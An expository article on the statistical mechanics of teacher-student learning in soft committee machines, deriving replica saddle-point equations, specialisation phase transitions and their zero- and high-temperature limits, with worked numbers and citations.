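# Replica saddle-point equations for teacher–student learning in networks with hidden units

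## What is teacher–student learning, and what are order parameters?

Teacher–student learning is a model problem in the theory of neural networks. A network with fixed weights, the teacher, labels a set of random inputs, and a second network, the student, adjusts its weights to reproduce the labels. Because theorists know the teacher exactly, they can calculate the student's error after a given number of examples and plot it as a learning curve. For inputs with many components, the curve depends on a few numbers, the overlaps between the weight vectors of the two networks. The typical overlaps solve a closed set of conditions called the saddle-point equations. Physicists derive these with the replica method, which they first developed for disordered magnets.

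The approach goes back to Elizabeth Gardner, who in 1987 and 1988 calculated the volume of weight space that stores a given set of random patterns. *The space of interactions in neural networks* (1989) describes such a calculation as a count of networks (an entropy) with a given number of errors (an energy). In *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (1992), Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby applied the same physics to a student that has to find a rule, and so studied generalisation rather than storage.

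Classical learning theory bounds a network's error for the worst possible data, including data with random labels that follow no rule. Krzakala (2019), in a set of conference slides, calls this a very pessimistic scenario and says that physicists study models of data instead. The data are then artificial, but Thériault (2025), in *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics*, defends this approach by comparing it to building a bridge from ice-cream sticks, which still gives a rough idea of the physics of a real bridge.

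### The two networks

An input x has N independent random components, each with mean zero and variance one. Each of the student's K hidden units forms a weighted sum of these components and applies an activation function g to it. The output is the rescaled sum over units:

σ(x) = (1/√K) Σ_j g(w_j·x/√N), with j = 1, …, K.

Training changes only the weight vectors w_j. The weights from the hidden units to the output are equal and fixed, so each unit has an equal vote, and the network is called a committee machine. The committee is "hard" if its units output only a sign and "soft" if g is smooth. A convenient smooth choice is g(x) = erf(x/√2), an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and closely resembles the hyperbolic tangent.

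The teacher has the same form as the student, with vectors B_j in place of w_j and output τ(x). In *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks* (Oostwal, Straat and Biehl, 2019), the teacher's vectors are mutually orthogonal, and all vectors in both networks have length √N (usually described as unit length, after division by √N). A soft committee's output depends on the lengths of its weight vectors, so fixing the student's lengths assumes significant prior knowledge of the rule, as Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr acknowledge in *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines*.

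The student trains on P examples, indexed by μ, with training loss E = ½ Σ_μ [σ(x_μ) − τ(x_μ)]². Its generalisation error is ε_g = ½⟨[σ(x) − τ(x)]²⟩, where the angle brackets denote an average over fresh inputs. Seung and colleagues argued that for large networks, P generally has to grow in proportion to the number of adjustable weights before the error falls by a finite amount. There are NK such weights here, so α = P/(NK) is the natural measure of how much data the student has.

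### Why only the overlaps matter

Write u_j = w_j·x/√N for the input to the student's jth hidden unit, and v_j = B_j·x/√N for the teacher's. The two outputs depend on x only through these 2K numbers. Each of them is a sum of N independent random terms, and as long as no single term dominates, the central limit theorem makes the 2K numbers jointly Gaussian when N is large. (If the components of x are themselves Gaussian, this holds exactly at any N.) A Gaussian distribution with mean zero has no features beyond its covariances, and these take one line to compute, because different components of x are uncorrelated:

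⟨u_i u_j⟩ = w_i·w_j/N = Q_ij,  ⟨u_i v_j⟩ = w_i·B_j/N = R_ij,  ⟨v_i v_j⟩ = B_i·B_j/N = δ_ij,

where δ_ij is 1 for i = j and 0 otherwise. R_ij measures how similar the student's ith unit is to the teacher's jth, and Q_ij how similar two of the student's own units are. Two students with the same R and Q therefore have the same generalisation error, however different their individual weights.

Physicists call such quantities order parameters, after quantities like the magnetisation of a magnet, which summarises the state of a vast number of atoms in one number. With N = 1000 and K = 2, the student has 2000 weights but only five free overlaps: four R_ij and Q_12. In general there are K² + K(K−1)/2 free overlaps for any N. Afanah and Rosenow (2025), in *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine*, point out that in very wide networks, with K ≥ N, the overlaps outnumber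 the weights and the usual description becomes inconsistent, so the standard theory keeps K far below N.

The Gaussian argument also applies only to inputs not used in training. Training makes the weights depend on the training inputs, so for those inputs the terms in the sum are no longer independent.

### The error formula

Expanding the square in ε_g leaves averages of products g(u)g(v) over pairs of Gaussian variables. For g(x) = erf(x/√2) there is a short way to do them. The value erf(u/√2) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable z lies below u, minus the probability that it lies above; in other words, it is the average of sign(u − z). A product of two such factors is then the average of sign(u − z₁) sign(v − z₂), with independent z₁ and z₂. For two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, the average product of signs is (2/π) arcsin ρ. Subtracting z₁ and z₂ raises each variance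 by one and leaves the covariance alone. So if u and v have variances a and b and covariance c,

⟨g(u) g(v)⟩ = (2/π) arcsin[c/√((1+a)(1+b))],

which is the expression in *Online Learning for the Random Feature Model in the Student-Teacher Framework* (2023). Unit-length vectors have a = b = 1, and the argument of the arcsine is simply half the overlap. The teacher–teacher terms contribute K times (2/π) arcsin(1/2) = 1/3, and the prefactor 1/(2K) turns this into 1/6. Altogether:

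ε_g = 1/6 + (1/(Kπ)) Σ_ij [arcsin(Q_ij/2) − 2 arcsin(R_ij/2)].

Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik give the formula in this form in *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines*, and *Generalisation dynamics of online learning in over-parameterised neural networks* (2019) gives the version for vectors of any length. The factor 1/K differs in some other papers. Biehl and colleagues omit it from their general formula, and Oostwal and colleagues have one too many in theirs, which contradicts their own correct statement that a student uncorrelated with the teacher has error 1/3.

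Since no hidden unit differs in kind from any other, the theory usually restricts itself to students with a single value R for the diagonal overlaps R_ii, a single value S for the off-diagonal R_ij, and a single value C for the off-diagonal Q_ij. For K = 2 the formula becomes

ε_g = 1/3 + (1/π) [arcsin(C/2) − 2 arcsin(R/2) − 2 arcsin(S/2)].

At R = S = C = 0, the student's vectors are orthogonal to the teacher's and to each other, and the error is 1/3. At the perfect match, R = 1 and S = C = 0, the term in R equals −(2/π)(π/6) = −1/3 and the error is zero. At R = S = 1/2 and C = 0, each student vector overlaps equally with both teacher vectors, and the error is 1/3 − (4/π) arcsin(1/4), or about 0.012. A student can therefore lose about 96 per cent of its initial error before any of its units matches a teacher unit.

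### A distribution over students

A finite data set does not single out one student, and different training runs end in different places. The statistical approach therefore works with a probability distribution over all allowed weights W, the Gibbs distribution:

p(W) = exp(−βE(W))/Z,  Z = ∫ dμ(W) exp(−βE(W)).

The measure dμ(W) restricts the integral to vectors of the right length, and the partition function Z normalises the distribution. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the distribution favours a low training loss. At β = 0 all weights are equally likely whatever the data, and as β grows the probability concentrates on the weights that minimise E. Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent on E with white noise of strength 2/β, converges to this distribution.

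Nobody trains large networks by sampling from a Gibbs distribution, so the choice needs justification. Ahr and colleagues argue that, under restrictive assumptions, stochastic gradient descent approximates a Gibbs distribution when its learning rate is infinitesimally small. Their second argument is more general. If an algorithm reaches each weight configuration with a probability that depends only on that configuration's training loss, then at any given loss it samples students with the same probabilities as the Gibbs distribution, and their typical overlaps agree. The amount of data at which the student suddenly improves may still differ, because it depends on how often the algorithm visits each level of loss.

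The quantity to calculate is ln Z. Its derivative with respect to β is minus the average training loss, and similar derivatives give other averages. For this reason, Coolen (2019) introduces the logarithm as a generating function in *The replica method and its applications in biomedical modelling and data analysis*. Z varies between data sets, but Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues (2025) note in *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* that the variance of ln Z/(NK) vanishes as N grows. The average over data sets therefore describes almost every data set. This average is the free entropy. Many papers instead use the free energy, −ln Z/β, whose minima are the maxima of the free entropy.

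Grouping the weight configurations in Z by their R and Q introduces the overlaps. Inside the integral, the weights are integration variables that do not depend on the data, so the Gaussian argument holds even for the training inputs when we average over data sets. Each group of students with the same R and Q then contributes the volume of weight space it fills, multiplied by a factor for how well those students fit the data. Both are exponential in N. We need the average of ln Z, which is harder to compute than the average of Z, and we use the replica method to compute it.

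### The Laplace method

Integrals over exponentials in N become easy when N is large. Consider a single student vector with overlap R to a single teacher vector. For large N the share of directions with overlap R is proportional to (1 − R²)^(N/2), so nearly all directions are nearly perpendicular to the teacher. Suppose that the data favour agreement by a factor exp(NaR), with some positive constant a. The sum over all students is then

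I = ∫ dR exp[N f(R)],  f(R) = aR + ½ ln(1 − R²),

with R running from −1 to 1. The first term of f grows as the student comes closer to the teacher; the second falls, because there are fewer such students. Setting the derivative to zero gives a = R/(1 − R²). For a = 1 the solution is R = (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618, where f is about 0.377.

Near this maximum, f is a parabola with second derivative −3.62, and exp(Nf) is a Gaussian bump with standard deviation 1/√(3.62N), which is 0.017 at N = 1000. The area under the bump gives I ≈ exp(0.377N) √(2π/(3.62N)). After taking the logarithm and dividing by N, the square root changes the result by only 0.003 at N = 1000 and by less than 0.00001 at N = 1,000,000. As N → ∞, (1/N) ln I approaches the largest value of f.

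Nearly all the students in the integral have an overlap close to the value that maximizes f, so 0.618 is the typical overlap, and a = R/(1 − R²) is a simple example of a saddle-point equation. With more hidden units, f depends on several overlaps, and its partial derivatives must all be zero at the same point. Any solution is called a fixed point. The name "saddle-point" comes from the full calculation, where some of the variables are complex and the relevant point is a saddle rather than a maximum.

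### Specialisation and phase transitions

A function of several overlaps can have several maxima, and the committee's symmetry is a reason to expect them. Exchanging two hidden units leaves the output unchanged, so the problem doesn't assign particular student units to particular teacher units. In an unspecialised state, R = S and every student unit overlaps equally with every teacher unit, as in the case with error 0.012 above. In a specialised state, R and S differ, normally with R > S, and each student unit matches one teacher unit. There are K! equivalent ways to pair them, and by convention the two units in a matching pair have the same number.

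These states also occur during training. In *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) followed a student with four hidden units and 784 inputs through stochastic gradient descent, using each example once. For a long stretch, all the student's overlaps with the teacher were roughly equal and the error stayed on a plateau. Then each hidden unit aligned with a single teacher unit, and the error dropped sharply.

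In the Gibbs distribution, the corresponding change happens as α grows, and it can take two forms, depending on K and the activation function. In a second-order, or continuous, transition, the maximum at R = S flattens and splits at a critical α, and the new maxima move gradually away from the old position. Iron becomes magnetised in the same way when it cools through its Curie temperature. The difference R − S grows from zero, and in the continuous transitions that Oostwal and colleagues found, it grows as the square root of the distance beyond the critical point. The learning curve has a kink at the critical α but no jump.

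In a first-order, or discontinuous, transition, a second maximum appears at a distance from the first while the first still exists. The new maximum starts lower and rises as α increases. If the two differ in height by δ, their probabilities differ by a factor of exp(Nδ), so for large N the typical student switches as soon as the new maximum is higher, and the error falls abruptly. The old maximum survives as a metastable state, much as water can stay liquid below its freezing point, and a training run that starts near it may remain there for a very long time. Biehl and colleagues distinguish three values of α: one where the specialised state first appears, one where it becomes the global optimum, and one where the unspecialised state stops being locally stable. Between the second and third values, nearly all the probability in the Gibbs distribution lies on the specialised state, but a run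 that begins unspecialised can stay that way.

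## How does the replica calculation produce the saddle-point equations?

The logarithm makes the free entropy, ⟨ln Z⟩/(NK), hard to compute. We could average Z itself one example at a time, because the training inputs appear inside the integral over students, but the logarithm outside the integral prevents this.

Averaging Z before taking the logarithm, known as the annealed approximation, generally gives the wrong answer. Suppose that ln Z varies between data sets as a Gaussian variable with mean a and variance b. Then ⟨Zⁿ⟩ = exp(na + n²b/2), and setting n = 1 gives ln⟨Z⟩ = a + b/2, while ⟨ln Z⟩ = a. If a and b both grow in proportion to N, the relative fluctuations of ln Z vanish for large N, but the error b/2 grows in proportion to N because a few rare data sets with a huge Z dominate ⟨Z⟩. The approximation becomes exact only in the limit of very noisy training.

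### The replica identity

The way around the logarithm is to compute powers of Z. For small n, Zⁿ = exp(n ln Z) = 1 + n ln Z + …, and therefore

⟨ln Z⟩ = ∂⟨Zⁿ⟩/∂n at n = 0.

In the Gaussian example, the derivative of exp(na + n²b/2) at n = 0 is a, as it should be. When n is a whole number, Zⁿ is the partition function of n students, called replicas, that share a data set and do not otherwise interact. We calculate ⟨Zⁿ⟩ for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, find a formula in which n appears as an ordinary variable, and use that formula near n = 0.

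Coolen traces the identity to Marc Kac in 1968 and its first use in physics to Sherrington and Kirkpatrick in 1975. He also points out that the calculation holds only for whole-number n, so the last step assumes that the formula can be continued to n = 0. It also assumes that the limits of large N and small n can be exchanged. More laborious methods have since confirmed results obtained in this way.

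### From P examples to one

The running case is the soft committee of Ahr and colleagues, with erf units, an orthogonal teacher and weight vectors of length √N. Give each replica an index a from 1 to n. Then

Zⁿ = ∫ Π_a dμ(W^a) Π_μ exp{−(β/2) Σ_a [σ^a(x_μ) − τ(x_μ)]²}.

The inputs x_μ are independent and have the same distribution, so the average over data sets is a product of P equal factors:

⟨Zⁿ⟩ = ∫ Π_a dμ(W^a) exp(−P G),

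G = −ln ⟨exp{−(β/2) Σ_a [σ^a(x) − τ(x)]²}⟩,

where the remaining average is over a single input x. All P examples have collapsed into one function G of the weights. The replicas, which were independent for any given data set, are now coupled, because the average of a product over the same random input is not the product of the averages.

Like the generalisation error, G depends on the weights only through the overlaps

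R^a_ij = w^a_i·B_j/N and Q^ab_ij = w^a_i·w^b_j/N.

The overlaps with a = b are those within one student, as before. The overlaps with a ≠ b measure how similar two students are when drawn independently from the Gibbs distribution for the same data.

To change from an integral over weights to an integral over overlaps, we insert a factor of one for every overlap, in the form 1 = ∫ dQ δ(Q − w·w′/N). The delta function δ(y) is zero except at y = 0 and has total area one. Doing the weight integral first gives

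⟨Zⁿ⟩ = ∫ dQ dR exp{N [s(Q,R) − αK G(Q,R)]},

where P/N = αK, and exp(Ns) is the volume of weight space in which the replicas have exactly these overlaps. (In the printed definition of s, Ahr and colleagues multiply the inner products by N where they should divide.) The function s is the entropic term and −αKG the energetic term. The number of overlaps does not grow with N, so the Laplace method applies: for large N, ln⟨Zⁿ⟩/N is the value of s − αKG at a stationary point.

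### The entropic term

Collect all nK student vectors and the K teacher vectors, and let Ω be the square matrix of their mutual overlaps, with (n+1)K rows. The result is

s = ½ ln det Ω + constant.

Many replica calculations find the volume of the space of vectors with a given overlap matrix Ω by writing each delta function as a Fourier integral. This adds a "conjugate" variable for every overlap, which a second saddle-point calculation must eliminate. Ahr and colleagues give a shorter derivation by a change of variables. The vectors form the columns of a matrix J with N rows, so the condition on the overlaps is JᵀJ = NΩ. If we write Ω = AᵀA and substitute J = J′A, each of the N rows of J′ is multiplied by A, so the volume element gains a factor (det A)^N. The condition becomes J′ᵀJ′ = N·1, which doesn't involve Ω. Rewriting the delta functions contributes only a power of det A whose exponent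 does not grow with N. Since det Ω = (det A)², the logarithm of the volume divided by N is ½ ln det Ω plus a constant for large N.

This argument integrates over every vector in J, including the teacher's, even though those are fixed. The volume is the same for any set of orthogonal teacher vectors, so integrating over them adds only a constant and makes no difference.

With one student vector and one teacher vector, Ω has ones on the diagonal and R elsewhere. Its determinant is 1 − R², so the formula gives ½ ln(1 − R²), as in the earlier single-vector example.

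### Why the cross-overlaps must be of order 1/K

The matrix Ω still has far too many entries, so Ahr and colleagues keep only the three values R, S and C introduced earlier within each replica. For pairs of different replicas, they likewise keep only two values, the overlap q between units with the same index and the overlap p between units with different indices.

The variance of the student's output σ is the sum of all K² covariances between hidden units, divided by K. The K diagonal terms contribute 1/3, as they do for the teacher, and the K(K−1) off-diagonal terms contribute about (K−1)C/π when C is small. For large K, C therefore has to be of order 1/K, because if it stayed of order one, the student's output variance would grow in proportion to K while the teacher's stayed at 1/3, and the training loss would become very large.

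The same then holds for S and p. Take the sum of a student's K weight vectors and the sum of the teacher's, each divided by √(NK). Their squared lengths are 1 + (K−1)C and 1, and their inner product is R + (K−1)S. An inner product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so (K−1)S has to stay of order one. Comparing the sums of two replicas gives the same result for p. We can therefore write

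S = Ŝ/K, C = Ĉ/K, p = p̂/K,

with Ŝ, Ĉ and p̂ of order one. To leading order, R and q are then themselves measures of specialisation. In an unspecialised state R = S, so R is of order 1/K and counts as zero.

### The energetic term

With overlaps of this size, each output is a sum of many weakly correlated terms. For K large, but still much smaller than N, the n student outputs and the teacher's output are jointly Gaussian. Let M be their covariance matrix. For erf units, the arcsine formula gives its entries:

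- for one student's output with itself, M₀ = 1/3 + Ĉ/π;
- for the outputs of two replicas, M₁ = [2 arcsin(q/2) + p̂]/π;
- for a student and the teacher, M_τ = [2 arcsin(R/2) + Ŝ]/π;
- for the teacher with itself, 1/3.

The exponent in G is a quadratic form in these outputs. Put them in a vector σ = (σ¹, …, σⁿ, τ), and define the matrix B, without an index, by σᵀBσ = Σ_a (σ^a − τ)². Written out, B has ones on the diagonal in the n student places, n in the teacher's corner, −1 between each student and the teacher, and zeros elsewhere. The Gaussian average of exp(−½βσᵀBσ) is one over the square root of det(1 + βMB), so

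G = ½ ln det(1 + βMB).

Only the errors σ^a − τ matter here, and the determinant equals that of the smaller n × n matrix 1 + βE, where E is the covariance matrix of the errors. The off-diagonal entries of E are L = M₁ − 2M_τ + 1/3, and its diagonal entries are L + V, with V = M₀ − M₁. L is the mean squared error of the students' average output under the Gibbs distribution, and V is the variance of individual students' outputs around that average.

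### Replica symmetry and the limit n → 0

The replica-symmetric ansatz is the further assumption that every pair of replicas has the same q and p. It is the natural first guess because the replicas are interchangeable by construction. In Coolen's physical interpretation, the overlaps between different pairs of replicas reproduce the distribution of the overlap between two independently sampled students. If that overlap fluctuates negligibly in a large system, its distribution is a single spike, so all pairs must have the same overlap. The ansatz fails when the Gibbs distribution splits into many separate clusters of students, because the overlap then depends on whether the two students come from the same cluster.

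The ansatz also makes n an ordinary variable. An n × n matrix with x + y on the diagonal and y everywhere else has the eigenvalue x, repeated n − 1 times, and the eigenvalue x + ny. Hence

ln det = n ln x + ln(1 + ny/x) ≈ n [ln x + y/x] for small n.

This step turns an expression defined for a whole number of copies n into a formula that also makes sense for n = 0.2 or n → 0. For the energetic term, x = 1 + βV and y = βL, so G = (n/2)[ln(1 + βV) + βL/(1 + βV)].

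For the entropic term, we can split Ω into K separate blocks because the hidden units are equivalent. One block describes the sum of the weight vectors over hidden units, and K − 1 identical blocks describe differences between units. In each block, eliminating the teacher's row subtracts the square of the student–teacher overlap from every entry. The difference blocks then have x = 1 − q and y = q − R². The sum block has x = 1 + Ĉ − q − p̂ and y = q + p̂ − (R + Ŝ)².

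This block is not negligible, although a single block out of K normally would be. The summed vector has only N components, so the αNK examples determine it very precisely, and the sums of two replicas differ very little. Ahr and colleagues find that the derivative with respect to Ŝ can vanish only if x in this block is of order 1/K. We therefore write 1 + Ĉ − q − p̂ = t/K, with t of order one, and use Ĉ = q + p̂ − 1 everywhere else.

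Adding the terms and dividing by nK gives the free entropy Φ = ⟨ln Z⟩/(NK), up to a constant:

Φ = −(α/2) [ln(1 + βV) + βL/(1 + βV)] + ½ [ln(1 − q) + (q − R²)/(1 − q)] + [q + p̂ − (R + Ŝ)²]/(2t).

This is the free energy of Ahr and colleagues, up to a sign and a factor of two. The integral over NK weights has become a function of five numbers: R, q, Ŝ, p̂ and t.

### The equations for the soft committee

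Three of the five derivatives give simple results. We define D = 1 + βV, which does not depend on p̂ because p̂ cancels between M₀ and M₁.

- The derivative with respect to t vanishes if q + p̂ = (R + Ŝ)².
- The derivative with respect to p̂ vanishes if t = πD/(αβ).
- The derivative with respect to Ŝ vanishes if R + Ŝ = αβt/(πD), which is 1 by the previous condition.

So R + Ŝ = 1 and q + p̂ = 1, and therefore Ĉ = 0. To leading order, the sum of the student's weight vectors equals the sum of the teacher's, for any α > 0 and whether or not the student has specialised. An unspecialised student can therefore have a low error, because erf(x/√2) is nearly linear for moderate inputs and the linear part of the output depends only on that sum.

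What remains are two equations for R and q. With

m(x) = [2 arcsin(x/2) + 1 − x]/π and h(x) = 2/√(4 − x²) − 1,

the spread is V = 1/3 − m(q), the error of the average output is L = 1/3 + m(q) − 2m(R), and the last two derivatives vanish if

R/(1 − q) = αβ h(R)/(πD),

(q − R²)/(1 − q)² = αβ² L h(q)/(πD²).

These are the saddle-point equations of the large soft committee, with the entropic term on the left side of each and the contribution from the data on the right. The function h measures how far the hidden units are from linear. It is zero at x = 0, grows as x²/8, and is only 0.155 at x = 1. If g were exactly linear, h would be zero and R would be zero at every α, because a linear committee's output depends only on the summed vector and gives no information about individual units.

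Any solution also gives the two errors. The generalisation error is ½(L + V), which simplifies to 1/3 − m(R). The average training loss per example is minus the derivative of Φ with respect to β, divided by α. The overlaps also change with β, but this has no effect to first order, since Φ is stationary in them. The result is

ε_t = ½ [V/D + L/D²].

D is larger than one whenever V is positive, so the training error is lower than the generalisation error. The gap between them grows with β and with the spread between students.

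### Finding solutions and choosing between them

R = q = 0 solves both equations for every α and β, because h(0) = 0. This is the unspecialised state. Other solutions require a numerical search, and here there is a shortcut. Dividing the second equation by the first removes α:

(q − R²)/[(1 − q)R] = βL h(q)/[D h(R)].

So we can pick a value of R, solve this for q, and read off the α at which the pair is a solution. At β = 10 the results are:

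| R | q | α |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 7.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.37 | 7.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 7.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 8.7 |

The α required for a specialised solution is smallest near R = 0.6, where it is about 7.1. Below this value, the unspecialised solution R = q = 0 exists, but there is no solution with R > 0. At α = 7.4, there are also two specialised solutions, at R = 0.5 and R = 0.7.

We rank the solutions by their free entropy Φ. At α = 7.4, Φ is about −1.00 for the unspecialised solution, −1.04 at R = 0.5 and −1.03 at R = 0.7. The solution at R = 0.5 is the dip between two peaks, and the one at R = 0.7 is a metastable state. The unspecialised state still has the largest free entropy, so a typical student is unspecialised. At α = 8.7, the specialised state at R = 0.8 has the larger free entropy, with Φ = −1.14 compared with −1.18 for the unspecialised state. The two are equal at α of about 8.0,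 where the first-order transition takes place at this β.

The stationary point that describes a typical student need not be a maximum of Φ in every variable. The number of replica pairs, n(n−1)/2, is negative for n between 0 and 1, so a maximum with respect to q becomes a minimum as n goes to 0. The peaks and the dip appear when we solve for q at each R and then treat Φ as a function of R alone. In general, we therefore find all the stationary points and compare their values of Φ, rather than maximising Φ over all the overlaps at once.

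### The general form for any loss and activation function

The derivation above used squared loss, erf units and weight vectors of fixed length. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues drop these restrictions. They allow any loss ℓ and activation function g, noise in the teacher's labels, and outputs that are either real numbers or class labels. The output weights are known but need not be equal. They replace the fixed length with weight decay, a penalty (λ/2)|W|² added to the student's training loss. They also add a bias term to remove the mean of the output, which would otherwise grow as √K for activation functions such as ReLU, max(0, x).

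They collect the overlaps in three K × K matrices:

- m contains the overlaps between the teacher's units and the student's, so it measures what the student has learned about the rule.
- q contains the overlaps between two students sampled independently for the same data, so it measures how far the data determine the student, rightly or wrongly.
- v is the difference between a student's overlaps with itself and q, so it measures how widely individual students scatter around their average.

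The free entropy is the stationary value of

Φ(m, q, v) = (1/K) G_SI(m, q, v) + α G_E(m, q, v).

The entropic potential G_SI is again the logarithm of a determinant. In matrix form, and up to a constant, it is

G_SI = ½ [ln det v + tr v⁻¹(q − mᵀm) − βλ tr(q + v)].

The first two terms generalize ln(1 − q) + (q − R²)/(1 − q), and the last comes from weight decay. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues give G_SI for matrices with equal diagonal entries and equal off-diagonal entries. Their main text has an off-diagonal parameter of q in one place where the diagonal one belongs, but their supplement gives the correct expression.

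The energetic potential has the form

G_E = E_ξ ∫ dy Z_T(y, ξ) ln Z_S(y, ξ),

with ξ a vector of K independent standard Gaussian variables. It describes a single example in three steps. First, ξ fixes the average inputs to the student's hidden units, q^(1/2) ξ, where the average is over the Gibbs distribution. Second, given these, the inputs to the teacher's units are Gaussian with mean m q^(−1/2) ξ and covariance 1 − m q⁻¹ mᵀ, and Z_T is the resulting probability of the label y. Third, an individual student's inputs scatter around the average with covariance v, and Z_S is the average of exp(−βℓ) over this scatter. A large m makes the label more predictable from the average student, and a small v means that every student stays close to that average. For squared loss and large K, G_E reduces to the expression in L and V above, apart from a term for label noise.

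For general K, these are matrix equations, and solving them analytically is usually impossible. For large K, Pérez Ortiz and colleagues therefore write each matrix as the sum of a diagonal part and a uniform part, for example m = m_d·1 + (m_a/K)·J, where J is the matrix of ones. This leaves six unknowns. In the running case, m_d and m_a correspond to R and Ŝ, and q_d and q_a to q and p̂. The factor 1/K is needed for the same reason as before, because K(K−1) cross-overlaps of order one would make the variance of the output diverge.

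The activation function now enters only through the average of g(x₁)g(x₂) over two correlated Gaussian variables and through derivatives of that average. The arcsine formula gives the average for erf units, and for other units it can be evaluated numerically as a two-dimensional integral.

Pérez Ortiz and colleagues solve the six equations with iterative methods such as Newton's, which start from a guess and correct it repeatedly. The solution reached depends on the initial guess, so finding every branch requires several starting points. At large K, the sum v_d + v_a shrinks as 1/K, for the same reason that the summed vector was so well determined in the running case, and small errors in the sum have large effects. Replacing the sum by χ/K and solving for χ makes the iteration more stable.

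The equations also show why the amount of data P has to grow with NK for the hidden units to specialise. If P is only proportional to N, the equations for the diagonal parts give m_d = q_d = 0, so the unspecialised state is the only solution.

When the saddle-point equations have several solutions, Pérez Ortiz and colleagues take the one with the largest free entropy Φ as the equilibrium state and treat the others as metastable. Their clearest example uses the activation function g(x) = x², with K = 10, β = 10 and λ = 0.1. Up to α of about 0.7, the only solution is unspecialised. Above that, two more solutions appear, and all three persist as α grows. One of the new solutions is specialised, with m_d and q_d both positive, and it has the largest Φ of the three. In the other, which they call the memorisation branch, q_d is positive but m_d is zero, so independently sampled students resemble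 one another but not the teacher.

There are fewer unknowns in the Bayes-optimal case, where the student uses the exact posterior with the teacher's prior and noise level. The teacher is then statistically indistinguishable from another sampled student, so m = q and the student's self-overlaps equal the teacher's. For large K, only q_d and q_a remain.

### The zero-temperature limit

The minimum of the training loss follows from the same calculation if β goes to infinity at the end, because

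min E = −lim (1/β) ln Z for β → ∞.

The limit needs some care, since several terms in Φ then diverge. If the loss has a single minimum, the Gibbs distribution contracts around it. Near a minimum with curvature c, a weight fluctuates with variance 1/(βc), so the squared distance between two sampled students falls as 1/β, and their overlap approaches its largest possible value at the same rate:

q ≈ 1 − δq/β,

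where δq is a single number that stays finite. It replaces q as the unknown.

Baldassi, Malatesta and colleagues (2023), in *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks*, carry this out for a single unit with weights of length √N and random labels. Let ℓ(u) be the loss per example as a function of u, the input to the unit multiplied by the correct label. There is no teacher to overlap with, and in the simplest version of their model the free entropy is

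Φ = 1/[2(1−q)] + ½ ln(1−q) + α ∫Dz₀ ln ∫Dz₁ exp[−βℓ(√q z₀ + √(1−q) z₁)],

where Dz stands for an average over a standard Gaussian variable. Substituting 1 − q = δq/β makes the first term grow as β, while the logarithm grows only as ln β and drops out. In the inner integral, rescaling z₁ by √β puts a factor β in front of the whole exponent, so the largest value of the exponent dominates, by the Laplace method once more. The result is

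lim Φ/β = 1/(2δq) + α ∫Dz₀ max_z [−z²/2 − ℓ(z₀ + √δq z)].

For each z₀, the integral becomes an optimisation problem over z. Moving z away from zero lowers the loss on the example but adds a penalty of z²/2. If z* is the optimal z, setting the derivative with respect to δq to zero gives 1/δq = α ∫Dz₀ (z*)².

For the loss ℓ(u) = u²/2, we can check the recipe against an exact result. The best choice is z* = −√δq z₀/(1 + δq), and the equation becomes (1 + δq)² = α δq², so δq = 1/(√α − 1). The minimum loss is then N(√α − 1)²/2. Minimising this loss on the sphere is the same as finding the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix Σ_μ x_μx_μᵀ/N, which random-matrix theory gives as (√α − 1)², in agreement with the replica result.

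In this example, the scaling breaks down as α falls to 1, where δq diverges. Below α = 1 there are fewer examples than weights, so a subspace of weight vectors has zero loss and two sampled students differ however large β is.

The soft committee behaves in a similar way. On the specialised branch near q = 1, V is approximately h(1)(1 − q)/π, and the first of the two saddle-point equations reduces to

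1 − q ≈ π/[h(1) β(α − 1)] ≈ 20.3/[β(α − 1)].

So δq is 20.3/(α − 1), which again diverges when the number of examples falls to the number of weights. The factor 20.3 is large because h(1) is small, which means the hidden units are so close to linear that the loss changes little along the directions that distinguish one unit from another.

A loss that counts misclassified examples needs no such rescaling as long as some weights make no errors. These weights fill a region of finite volume, and the Gibbs distribution is uniform over it at β = ∞. Baldassi and colleagues can therefore set exp(−β) to zero in the formulas, and q stays below 1 until there are so many examples that the region shrinks to a point.

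In the general potential of Pérez Ortiz and colleagues, the matrix v corresponds to 1 − q. When β goes to infinity at fixed λ, m and q stay finite and v shrinks as 1/β, so the unknown to solve for is βv. In their supplement, v grows in proportion to β. This must be a slip, because v measures the scatter between students, which has to vanish as they settle into a minimum.

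## What do the equations say when training is very noisy?

The saddle-point equations simplify a great deal when β is small and noise dominates the training. Letting β go to zero with a fixed data set is of no use, because at β = 0 the Gibbs distribution ignores the data altogether. The useful limit adds examples at the same time, so that

α̂ = βα = βP/(NK)

stays finite. Physicists call it the high-temperature limit, since 1/β plays the part of a temperature. The quenched and annealed averages then agree and the replicas are no longer necessary. The replica calculation for the soft committee also needed a large K. The noisy limit has no such restriction, and for K = 2 the position of the phase transition comes out by hand.

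### Why the quenched and annealed averages agree

In the replica calculation, the data entered through the function G, which describes a single example and carries a factor P in the exponent. Write e_a = ½[σ^a(x) − τ(x)]² for the loss of replica a on that example, so that the average of e_a is the generalisation error of that replica. For small β,

G = −ln⟨exp(−β Σ_a e_a)⟩ = β Σ_a ⟨e_a⟩ − (β²/2) Var(Σ_a e_a) + …

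Since βP = α̂NK, multiplying by P turns the first term into α̂NK Σ_a ⟨e_a⟩, which stays finite per weight. The second term has one more factor of β and vanishes. It is the first term in which two replicas interact, through the covariance of e_a and e_b. Without it, ⟨Zⁿ⟩ is the product of n identical factors ⟨Z⟩, and the replica identity gives ⟨ln Z⟩ = ln⟨Z⟩.

With so many examples per weight, the random variations in a particular data set average out, so every student's training loss is close to P times its generalisation error. Training and generalisation error therefore coincide in this limit.

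The quenched free entropy of the large soft committee gives the same result. As β goes to zero, its data term becomes −α̂(L + V)/2, which is −α̂ε_g. Afanah and Rosenow use the same expansion to check their replica calculation in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation* (2026). In both cases the saddle-point equation for q reduces to q = R², so two students trained on the same data resemble each other only to the extent that both resemble the teacher.

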